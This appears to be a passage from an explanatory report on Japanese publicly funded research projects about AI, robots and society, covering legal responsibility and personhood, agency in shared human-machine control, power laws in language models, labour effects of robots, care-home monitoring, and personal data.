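The team also studied how people blame robots. Participants repeatedly played a game with a robot that was like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or act selfishly. The researchers controlled the robot so that the game would fail. Participants who thought the robot was more capable of acting for itself tended to see it less as the cause of the failure, while those who thought it was more capable of emotion tended to hold it more responsible. The size of the loss made no difference. Asada took the results as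 support for the idea that responsibility rises with autonomy, but this is a strange reading because the robot seemed less to blame when participants thought it was more autonomous. The findings are correlations, and the team warned that they might depend on the task.

A larger online survey showed respondents films of fictional accidents involving a conversational robot, a self-driving car and a powered suit. The team wrote the cases with Matsuura's and Yoshida's projects and with staff from Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo. Respondents held the robot less responsible than its maker or user. They were also more willing to ask the maker for an apology and an explanation than to see the maker punished.

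The legal group rejected personhood for the time being. Its members studied two difficult cases from the law of persons: whether Japan's emperor has constitutional rights, and the position of slaves in Roman law. They raised three objections:

- The law makes someone a person simply because they were born human. If it added a test based on some essential quality of persons, it could end up excluding human beings who fail the test.
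- Existing company law can already handle compensation and questions of who may act for whom, so a new status would add little.
- Companies could use artificial persons to escape their own responsibility.

The second objection is the main one, and it answers much of the original case. Someone still has to provide the money for a machine with legal status to pay its victims. If a company provides it, the law could make that company liable directly. The first objection is weaker, since legislators already give companies legal personality without applying any such test to human beings, and could probably do the same for machines.

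Another argument for personhood is that the law has already extended it to ships, idols and rivers. Visa Kurki, a leading scholar of legal personhood, doubted in 2022 that this was accurate, according to a researcher's grant report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of funded research. Kurki put more weight on whether an entity can act independently. This view leaves more room for machines to gain personhood in future than the legal group's objections do.

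Rejecting personhood still left existing law inadequate. Negligence and product defects are hard to prove when a system works by probability and will sometimes fail even if everyone has been careful. Inatani's group thought the law would either frighten developers or leave them too free. The group proposed wider use of strict liability, under which a maker pays without proof of fault, and arrangements based on deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets agreed conditions. The proposal fits the survey's finding that people mostly wanted makers to explain themselves.

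JST's evaluators judged the results sufficient and agreed that personhood was premature. They noted that the economy ministry's "Governance Innovation" report reflected the group's argument for liability rules suited to AI, but criticised Asada's final report for not explaining the alternative scheme in enough detail. They also found the links between the project's parts unclear. They had some reason to, since the liability proposals do not depend on the pain model.

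Some members still thought that the law might recognise AI as a kind of agent without making it a person. Inatani pursued this idea in a successor project with British partners, which JST funded from January 2020 to September 2023. In April 2020 the Robotics Society of Japan, of which Asada was president, set up a committee on robot law and ethics. *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (Inatani and Asada, 2021) lists Matsuura, Shimpo, Ema and the novelist Hideaki Sena among its members. Sena had written a short story about robot ethics for Asada's project.

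### From principles to legislation

Fumio Shimpo's project was closer to policymaking. Shimpo asked what legal, economic and business institutions a society would need if autonomous robots were in everyday use. He planned first to identify the issues, then to examine possible policies, and finally to recommend legislation. The project relied mainly on continuing study groups on AI and society, robot law, and shaping society with AI. These groups brought researchers together with companies, ministries and international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

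The project ended in March 2020, and JST's evaluators wrote that it had gone beyond recommendations to changes in actual rules. They credited it with contributions to:

- an OECD recommendation;
- the framework for moving personal data between Japan and the European Union;
- revisions of Japan's data protection law and of JIS Q 15001, a Japanese industrial standard for handling personal information.

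This is a considerable list for a project of three and a half years. But many governments, officials and experts shape such rules, and the evaluators did not say which provisions came from Shimpo's team. So it is hard to tell how different the rules would have been without the project.

Shimpo also proposed a basic law on emerging technologies, which would turn voluntary principles into binding ones. On the academic side, the team wanted to widen ELSI to "HELPS", for humanity, economics, law, politics and society, and later added creativity to the list. It also proposed what it provisionally called a "structural multi-stakeholder process".

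The economic and management work was much weaker. The team had chosen AI auditing and basic income as subjects, but the evaluators could not see what became of them. Shimpo merged the economics and management groups during the project, and the evaluators thought the groups had mostly worked separately. They also regretted that a project so central to HITE had worked little with other HITE projects, and accepted that HITE's managers should have done more to encourage collaboration. The project ended up mainly legal, although its title described a dialogue between law, economics, management and robotics.

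Shimpo later led research on legal and social norms for conversational AI. In a talk from that research, *構築的技術哲学としてのクリティカル・ロボティクス* (2023), Makoto Kureha proposed that philosophers and engineers build robots that challenge accepted values.

### Technology assessment for molecular robots

Ryuma Shineha and Akihiko Konagaya wanted to begin the discussion before there were products to regulate. Shineha's feasibility study had prepared for this with a trial online platform called NutShell, and Konagaya's with a survey of the issues that molecular robots raise.

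The full projects, which JST funded from October 2017 to March 2021, joined the two efforts. Shineha's team was to find issues by analysing media coverage and by horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change. Specialists and other stakeholders would then discuss and refine the issues on NutShell. These steps made up the team's system for real-time technology assessment, which Shineha planned to try on AI and molecular robotics.

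According to JST's reference file, Konagaya's team planned to use this system to gather opinions, draft guidelines for molecular robots that took account of them, debate the draft at workshops and symposia, and then repeat the cycle. Konagaya also planned to bring ELSI into an international student contest in molecular robotics, so that young researchers would encounter these questions early.

The pairing sensibly addressed a common weakness of technology assessment, that nobody has to use the results. Konagaya's team needed opinions for its guidelines and could tell Shineha's whether the system produced anything useful. The method has limits in such a new field, because the media can only report concerns that someone has already raised, and few people outside the laboratory are likely to have views on molecular robots. Specialists may therefore end up supplying most of the issues. A list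 of issues also can't show which harms will occur, so guidelines based on it would need revision as the technology developed.

Shineha has continued to study researchers' responsibilities and co-wrote *Histories of Scientific Responsibility in Japan and the United Kingdom* with Fujigaki and colleagues.

### Scenarios to 2040

Yuichi Washida planned several scenarios of Japan's information society up to about 2040. He chose a method called scanning, in which researchers start from scattered signs of change, including ones that don't fit current trends, and combine them into accounts of how society might develop. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions about when a technology will arrive, or draw up a roadmap of the steps towards it. Washida thought both methods tended to miss social changes that break suddenly with the past, which he wanted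 his scenarios to include.

The team would then use the scenarios to identify technical problems, gaps in social institutions and difficult choices for companies. In its detailed case, marketing, Washida wanted to examine how much of the work new information technology could replace from 2025 onwards, how the remaining work would change, and what marketing staff would find difficult or worrying.

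A scenario can show that a plan depends on an unexamined assumption, such as a company's belief that its customers will always be people. It doesn't give a probability, and several scenarios can contradict one another without any of them being a mistake. Washida's questions about marketing are easier to check because 2025 has passed, so researchers can compare the expected changes with what marketing staff now do.

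Japan's national forecasters now combine horizon scanning with older methods. *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026) describes a government survey published in March 2026 that used horizon scanning, a Delphi survey, scenarios and a study of the futures that young people and other citizens want. The forecasters expected people in 2050 to live with AI and robots as partners. Combining the methods makes sense because scanning can suggest possibilities that experts have overlooked, and experts in a Delphi survey can then judge how likely those possibilities are.

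### Values, concepts, fiction and media

**Arisa Ema** observed that people with different values increasingly live in separate groups, and that conflict can break out unexpectedly when a new technology brings them together. Ema planned a prototype system that would give researchers feedback during their work and help them notice values unlike their own. The system might warn researchers of a disagreement, but they would still have to decide whose values should prevail. Ema also planned to study who could run and maintain such a system. In 2017 Ema and HITE held two workshops at Miraikan, one on the ethics of autonomous systems for 30 people and one on AI and society for about 70.

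**Takayuki Suzuki** planned to update half a century of philosophical argument about AI and turn it into a shared set of concepts for developers and others. Suzuki would first ask whether an AI system could have virtues, in a broad sense, and then consider AI both as a tool that extends human abilities and as a different kind of intelligence that works with people. Philosophy can clarify what would count as a virtue in a machine, but whether a given system has it depends partly on how the system behaves. In the 2018 plan, Suzuki took it as background that nobody had yet built a general AI, so the project's conclusions would need regular revision.

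**Hirotaka Osawa** wanted to find out how science fiction had influenced AI research and then use fiction to design future technology. The team would survey past works, talk with writers, editors and researchers, and map the links between fiction, AI and society. It would also write new stories about how AI might enter daily life. Matsuura found that many of the public's images of autonomous machines came from fiction, where such machines usually bring tragedy, so new stories could widen the range of futures people consider. They can't show that any of these futures is likely, and a vivid story may make an improbable danger seem close.

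**Masahiko Shoji** planned to bring researchers, developers and media producers together for discussion, and to turn their ideas into a website, manga, animation and other media. The team would revise the material in response to readers and publish its methods so that others could continue the work. This was the only one of the 18 projects to run beyond March 2022, probably because HITE needed an outlet for other projects' results. JST lists it as running until March 2024, with direct costs of 46.5 million yen. Shoji's team could learn from readers' reactions whether the material was clear and interesting, but would need a separate study to find out whether it had changed how developers or the public acted.

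## Projects that worked by experiment, measurement, survey and fieldwork

The other eight projects were designed to measure or observe. Takako Yoshida's was the closest to the work on responsibility, because it was about whether people can tell when a machine, rather than they themselves, has caused something.

### Feeling in control of a machine

A person wearing a powered suit or sitting in a partly self-driving car shares control with a machine. If there is an accident, the user may wrongly feel that they caused it, and Yoshida worried that such users would accept blame they did not deserve.

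Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the sense of agency. They distinguish it from the sense of ownership, the feeling that a limb or tool is part of one's own body. In the account Yoshida adopted, the brain uses past experience to predict how a movement will look and feel, then compares the prediction with what the person senses. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the action. A machine that returns the expected feedback at the expected moment can therefore feel like part of the user. In the final report to JST, Yoshida offered this as an explanation of najimi between people and devices, but was unsure whether it was scientifically new.

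The team needed a robot that people could wear inside a brain scanner, where the strong magnetic field rules out most machinery, so it built a power-assist device for the arm, driven by very thin artificial muscles. Yoshida's *ウェアラブルロボット着用者の心理は量的に計測できるか*, a report on a related grant, describes safety checks for both the wearer and the scanner. The researchers then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to compare two conditions. In one, the robot moved as the wearer intended and felt like part of the body. In the other, the wearer lost that feeling, and activity appeared around the right angular gyrus, a region linked to telling oneself from others.

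JST's evaluators called this an important discovery but judged the project's results limited. The team had completed only preliminary scans, and the pandemic interrupted the main experiment and the analysis. Yoshida did not report how many people the team had scanned. Even a firm result would show only that the region tends to be active when people feel they have lost control, and the same activity could have other causes.

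Yoshida suggested that a wearer who blamed the robot for an accident could point to activity in this region as fairly objective evidence. But the wearer won't be in a scanner when the accident happens, so a court would have to rely on a later reconstruction.

Yoshida also came to doubt that finding the true agent was a good basis for the law. According to the final report, Yoshida's, Asada's and Matsuura's teams leaned towards making the AI or robot itself legally responsible, so that companies would concentrate on learning from accidents. This is hard to reconcile with the position of Asada's own legal group, which rejected legal personhood. The evaluators suggested that it would be simpler to treat agency and responsibility as separate questions. They also wanted the team to distinguish degrees of autonomy, and to say whether a wearer and a robot moving together are one agent or two.

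A second group worked with a professional pilot to build a virtual hang-glider. Users hung from real flying equipment, watched aerial film in a headset and felt wind from a fan. Of the visitors who gave an opinion, 97.4 per cent enjoyed it, but that is little evidence of who felt in control. The group had also planned to find out how many visitors later tried real flying, but the pandemic stopped that too. In a 2018 conference poster, Yoshida and a student, Takuya Nakayama, put the critical timing error for a natural first-person view in a headset at about 300 milliseconds, which is more useful to designers than the enjoyment figure.

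Other people's research on driving found that people need between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to take over from an automated system. Yoshida warned that a car that suddenly hands back control before a crash therefore gives its driver little chance to prevent it.

Taniyama and Yanagisawa (2023) have the opposite worry. In *FREE-ENERGY MODEL OF SENSE OF AGENCY FOR HUMAN-MACHINE INTERFACE DESIGN*, they argue that more autonomous machines weaken users' sense of agency, and with it their enjoyment and sense of responsibility. Both errors are possible, since a machine may match the user's predictions closely or hardly at all. Training probably matters too. AlphaGalileo, a science news service, reported an experiment in which people learned to move a cursor with finger gestures. Their sense of agency grew when they worked out the rules themselves, but not when they copied gestures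 they were shown. Ueda, in *Social modulation of sense of responsibility and subjective time experience*, has studied semi-automated movement in social settings, where users can compare themselves with people who have better or worse systems. Yoshida won two further grants and moved on to industrial robot arms that people operate over the internet.

### Testing AI against power laws

Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii wanted to judge how well AI fits human society without asking people how they felt. According to JST's *A coevolutionary study on society with respect to power laws*, language and financial markets have known statistical regularities, so researchers can check whether AI's output has them too.

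In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Word counts roughly follow one. If the most common word in a long text occurs 6,000 times, the second will occur about 3,000 times, the third 2,000 and the hundredth 60. Doubling the rank halves the count anywhere on the list. The counts fall slowly enough that a text contains many rare words. Similarly, very large price movements in markets are rare, but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

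Tanaka-Ishii's team studied two kinds of power law. One describes how often each element occurs, as with the word counts. The other describes long memory, the influence of distant parts of a sequence on each other. If the correlation between words halves every ten words, it falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after 100 words. If it instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance, the correlation at 100 words is still a tenth of what it is at one word. Long texts and price records keep some of this weak, long-range correlation.

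The project ran from October 2017 to March 2021, and JST's evaluators judged its results sufficient. According to the evaluators, the team found that mathematical models from before deep learning partly reproduced the frequencies but failed to reproduce the long memory. Only the most advanced deep-learning systems had begun to reproduce both, and only under certain conditions. The team saw this as the essence of the progress behind the AI boom of those years.

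The evaluators also reported that deep learning tends to discard what is rare because it works by statistics, and that its memory is restricted because it learns from a finite body of text. They concluded that AI was bound to fail in completely new situations and could not draw on past experience. They were judging the systems of early 2021, and their conclusion is too strong for current models, which have solved many problems that were new to them. The test is still useful because researchers can apply it to any new model, but passing it would not show that a text is true or sensible, since nonsense can have the right word frequencies.

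An investment system trained on a limited period of history, with few crashes in it, could give crashes too little weight. Tanaka-Ishii planned to bring together a group to discuss such problems, work through legal scenarios, and recommend rules for using AI within its limits in investment.

Tanaka-Ishii has since moved to Waseda University and continued the work on language. Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *自然言語の非線形性の計算論モデル*, measured the "correlation dimension" of texts, which describes how quickly the number of pairs of points counted as similar grows as the permitted distance between them increases. The dimension was about 6.5 in Japanese, English, German and Chinese, which means that doubling the permitted distance gives about 90 times as many pairs. The agreement between the four languages suggests a common property, but Tanaka-Ishii has not yet explained what produces it. Tanaka-Ishii next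 aims to develop an index of how well language models reason.

### What new technology does to work

Isamu Yamamoto's project began amid alarming forecasts about automation and jobs. MRI Research Associates (2019) contrasted two of them in *我が国におけるAI技術の導入に伴う雇用環境への影響に関する調査研究*. Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47 per cent of American employees were in jobs at high risk of replacement within 10 to 20 years. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put the average for 21 rich countries at 9 per cent, because they rated the tasks within each job rather than whole occupations. Neither figure measured what had happened at employers that had adopted AI.

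Yamamoto's feasibility study combined an online survey with interviews at companies. In the final report to JST, Yamamoto drew on the "task model" of labour economics, in which machines easily take over routine tasks but not services and intellectual work. JST's evaluators thought the study had done a lot in six months, but questioned whether AI that seems to act autonomously belongs on the same scale as other information technology. Daiji Kawaguchi, who led the other feasibility study on work, suspected that whether AI replaces or complements a worker depends on whether large digital datasets exist for the work and how hard the work's causes and effects are to grasp. According to JST's outline, Kawaguchi planned to refine this idea with scientists and engineers, then run a large survey to build a new database of occupations.

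JST had the two economists combine their work, and Kawaguchi led the research on industrial robots within Yamamoto's full project.

Yamamoto's group added questions to the Japan Household Panel Survey, which follows the same households from year to year. About 5,000 households took part in each of four annual rounds from fiscal 2018, and more than 90 per cent continued each time. The new questions covered workers' tasks, workplace technology, computer skills, productivity and how engaged they felt in their work.

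Yamamoto's final report to JST gives these main results:

- Workers who did more abstract tasks earned more, and those who did more routine or manual tasks earned less. The pattern changed little over time.
- Workers exposed to AI, robots or office automation were no more likely to lose their jobs. Women and part-timers among them were less likely to stop working.
- The new technologies went with higher wages, shorter hours, better mental health and more engagement.
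- Skill with spreadsheets or programming raised wages. To separate cause from effect, the group used the share of homes with computers in the area where each person had lived at age 15.
- Workers with more new technology at work moved to remote working sooner in the pandemic and were more likely to keep it up.

The mental health result differs from the feasibility study, in which AI seemed to increase stress. Yamamoto had considered that harm might appear just after a technology arrives and fade later, and a panel is a good way to check this. But a panel can't fully separate the effects of the technology from those of the employer, because a company may both buy new systems and keep its staff because it is growing.

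The larger problem is that only about 2 per cent of respondents had AI at work in January 2019, and about 3 per cent in January 2021. That is a few hundred workers at most, so the findings are mainly about other technologies.

Japan has used industrial robots on a large scale since the 1970s, and Kawaguchi's group digitised the manufacturers' association's long-run records. The group first used changes in robot prices to estimate how robots affected employment. Prices fell at different rates across industries because each industry uses different kinds of robot. When the price dropped by 1 per cent, companies used 1.54 per cent more robots and employment rose by 0.44 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the group's estimate that 1 per cent more robots raised employment by about 0.28 per cent.

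The group then compared about 300 commuting areas. Companies may buy robots because the local economy is already growing, so the group used German robot shipments to isolate the part of the increase in robots that came from technology rather than local conditions. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent. The comparable American estimate, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, was a fall of 1.6 per cent. Kawaguchi's group thought that robots had cut costs in Japan so much that companies expanded and kept production at home, which created more jobs than the robots replaced.

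This result holds only if German shipments have no other connection with Japanese jobs. A worldwide boom in cars, for instance, could increase both. The result also concerns factory robots in an exporting country, and AI may spread through offices differently. JST's evaluators rated the project's results sufficient and valued them as a counterweight to sensational media coverage. But they found the theory behind the robot estimates imprecise and doubted that it could predict the future labour market, which had been one of the project's aims.

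Yamamoto reported 12 interviews on early uses of new technology, apparently not counting three on finance done with a Cabinet Office institute. Companies that understood the technology did best, and their staff then moved to more advanced tasks. Many had adopted it because they were short of workers, which helps explain why they had not cut jobs. In banks, simple software that automates clerical steps had replaced more work than AI. Early adopters willing to talk to researchers are probably not typical, and the pandemic kept the number of interviews below what was planned.

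AI has since become much more common at work. Morikawa (2025), in *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場*, found in a November 2024 survey that 11.7 per cent of Japanese workers used AI in their jobs and another 35.5 per cent expected to. Yamamoto had asked about AI at the workplace, while Morikawa asked about workers' own use, so the increase is probably larger than the difference between their figures. Yamamoto's results provide a baseline from before generative AI spread, though they can't settle how it affects employment. The project arranged for other researchers to use the data.

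### Trust in care-home monitoring

Yamamoto's interviews suggested that technology works better where people understand it. Koji Kitamura studied how that understanding develops in care homes, where staff had little experience of AI. According to JST's evaluators, an earlier feasibility study had found that people's acceptance of monitoring varied with their situation and awareness.

In *過信と不信のプロセス分析に基づく見守り AI と介護現場との共進化支援*, Kitamura describes the full project as a repeated cycle of installing a system, interviewing staff and changing the system. The director of the Aizen-en care home led the group that studied staff attitudes. Before the first installation, staff knew of AI from television. Some hoped it would help, while others doubted they could use it or wondered whether it would make them unnecessary.

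| System | Response from staff | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras that recognised residents and measured their walking speed | Interesting, but one resident had slowed down for no clear reason | Added images of each walk |
| Walking speed with images | Reassuring, but too much to check, and they wanted to follow movement around the whole building | Brought in sensors worn in shoes, partly to protect privacy |
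| Routes and distances from the shoe sensors | Helpful for noticing inactive residents, but not for those who hardly walked | Analysed how residents stood up |
| Analysis of standing up | They wanted a warning before someone stood up in the dining room | Gave up on the warning, because tables and other residents blocked the view |
| Analysis of activity in bedrooms | Promising for dementia care and for getting to know new residents | Grouped days by pattern, and found one with unusually frequent repetitive actions such as opening and closing drawers |

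The images affected staff's trust the most. They showed staff that a resident had slowed down to chat with a carer, or that the software had made a mistake. Staff also noticed a resident who nearly fell, apparently because of unsuitable shoes. Staff became more confident in the system and clearer about its limits, and said they would not change a care plan because of walking speed alone.

Kitamura's team turned these observations into diagrams that linked each opinion to a function of the system and labelled it as over-trust, distrust, reasonable understanding or a positive reaction. They also marked what had changed someone's mind, such as seeing the reason for a result. Developers could use the diagrams to anticipate reactions elsewhere.

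The team also studied lawsuits over accidents in care homes and hospitals. Courts asked whether staff could have foreseen the accident, whether they took the available precautions, and whether someone had properly explained a device and chosen it for the right patient. Kitamura concluded that developers must explain a system's limits and foreseeable risks, and that care homes must plan how staff will respond to its results.

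Fieldwork of this kind is useful for finding reasons for trust that a questionnaire writer would not think of. It can't show how common those reasons are, and Kitamura did not report how many staff took part. The interviewers came from the project that had built the systems, so staff may have answered politely. The team had planned regular questionnaires, but the pandemic forced it to use online interviews and to show results from the bedrooms to staff without installing that system.

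JST's evaluators thought the main lesson applied well beyond care: people can't say what they need from a technology they don't know, so developers should give them a prototype early and improve it with them. They were dissatisfied that Kitamura had not involved residents or scholars from the humanities, although they had recommended this from the start. Leaving out residents matters because they were the people being observed, and relief among staff doesn't show that residents accept being watched. The evaluators also found the study of lawsuits shallow.

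More recently, Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025), in *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務*, compared care providers before and after they introduced robots, allowing for differences between staff in age, experience and other characteristics. This method can estimate a change in productivity, which Kitamura's could not, but it would not show why a carer distrusts a reading.

### Wellbeing, health information and personal data

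Hideyuki Ando and Seiji Bito also dealt with how technology affects people's state of mind. Ando argued that Western design guidelines for wellbeing concentrate on how happy each individual feels. Ando's team planned guidelines that would also give weight to relationships and to the value that arises from doing things together. Under such guidelines, a messaging service might aim for better conversations as well as satisfied users. The team wanted many kinds of people to help write the guidelines in an open process, and intended to work out how they would fit with law and policy. This process could establish what the participants valued, but to find out whether the guidelines improve anyone's wellbeing, researchers would have to compare products made with and without them.

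Bito, a doctor, treated health care as a small-scale model of a society in which everyone carries detailed information about themselves. More information does not always make decisions easier, because even a precise estimate of disease risk leaves patients uncertain whether they will get the disease, and it may make them more anxious. Bito planned to study how such information affects patients' perceptions, values and emotions, and how professionals can help them decide. Bito described anxiety as a reaction that arises when a person's sense of self is about to change, and wanted to suggest how people could take it into account in their decisions. Studying patients can show how people decide when the stakes are high, but may not show how they handle everyday information.

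Ryosuke Shibasaki's project, one of two on personal data, began with the records that people can collect from companies under a right to data portability. Combined, these records give a much fuller picture of a person, which is valuable but risky to share. Shibasaki planned to work through scenarios from the viewpoints of consumers, companies and society, and to design rules for how such data should circulate. The project's platform was to be software and a community of experts that would help the three sides negotiate.

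Koiti Hasida's project started from the premise that individuals manage their own data, deciding how it is used as far as their knowledge and skills allow. To find out whether people would accept this, Hasida planned to design services that benefited everyone involved fairly without too much work or worry, and to evaluate them in real settings. Such field tests could show what people do with their data, which scenarios like Shibasaki's can't, though scenarios can reveal conflicts of interest before a system exists. The results might not apply to the general public, because people willing to take part may be more comfortable with managing data.
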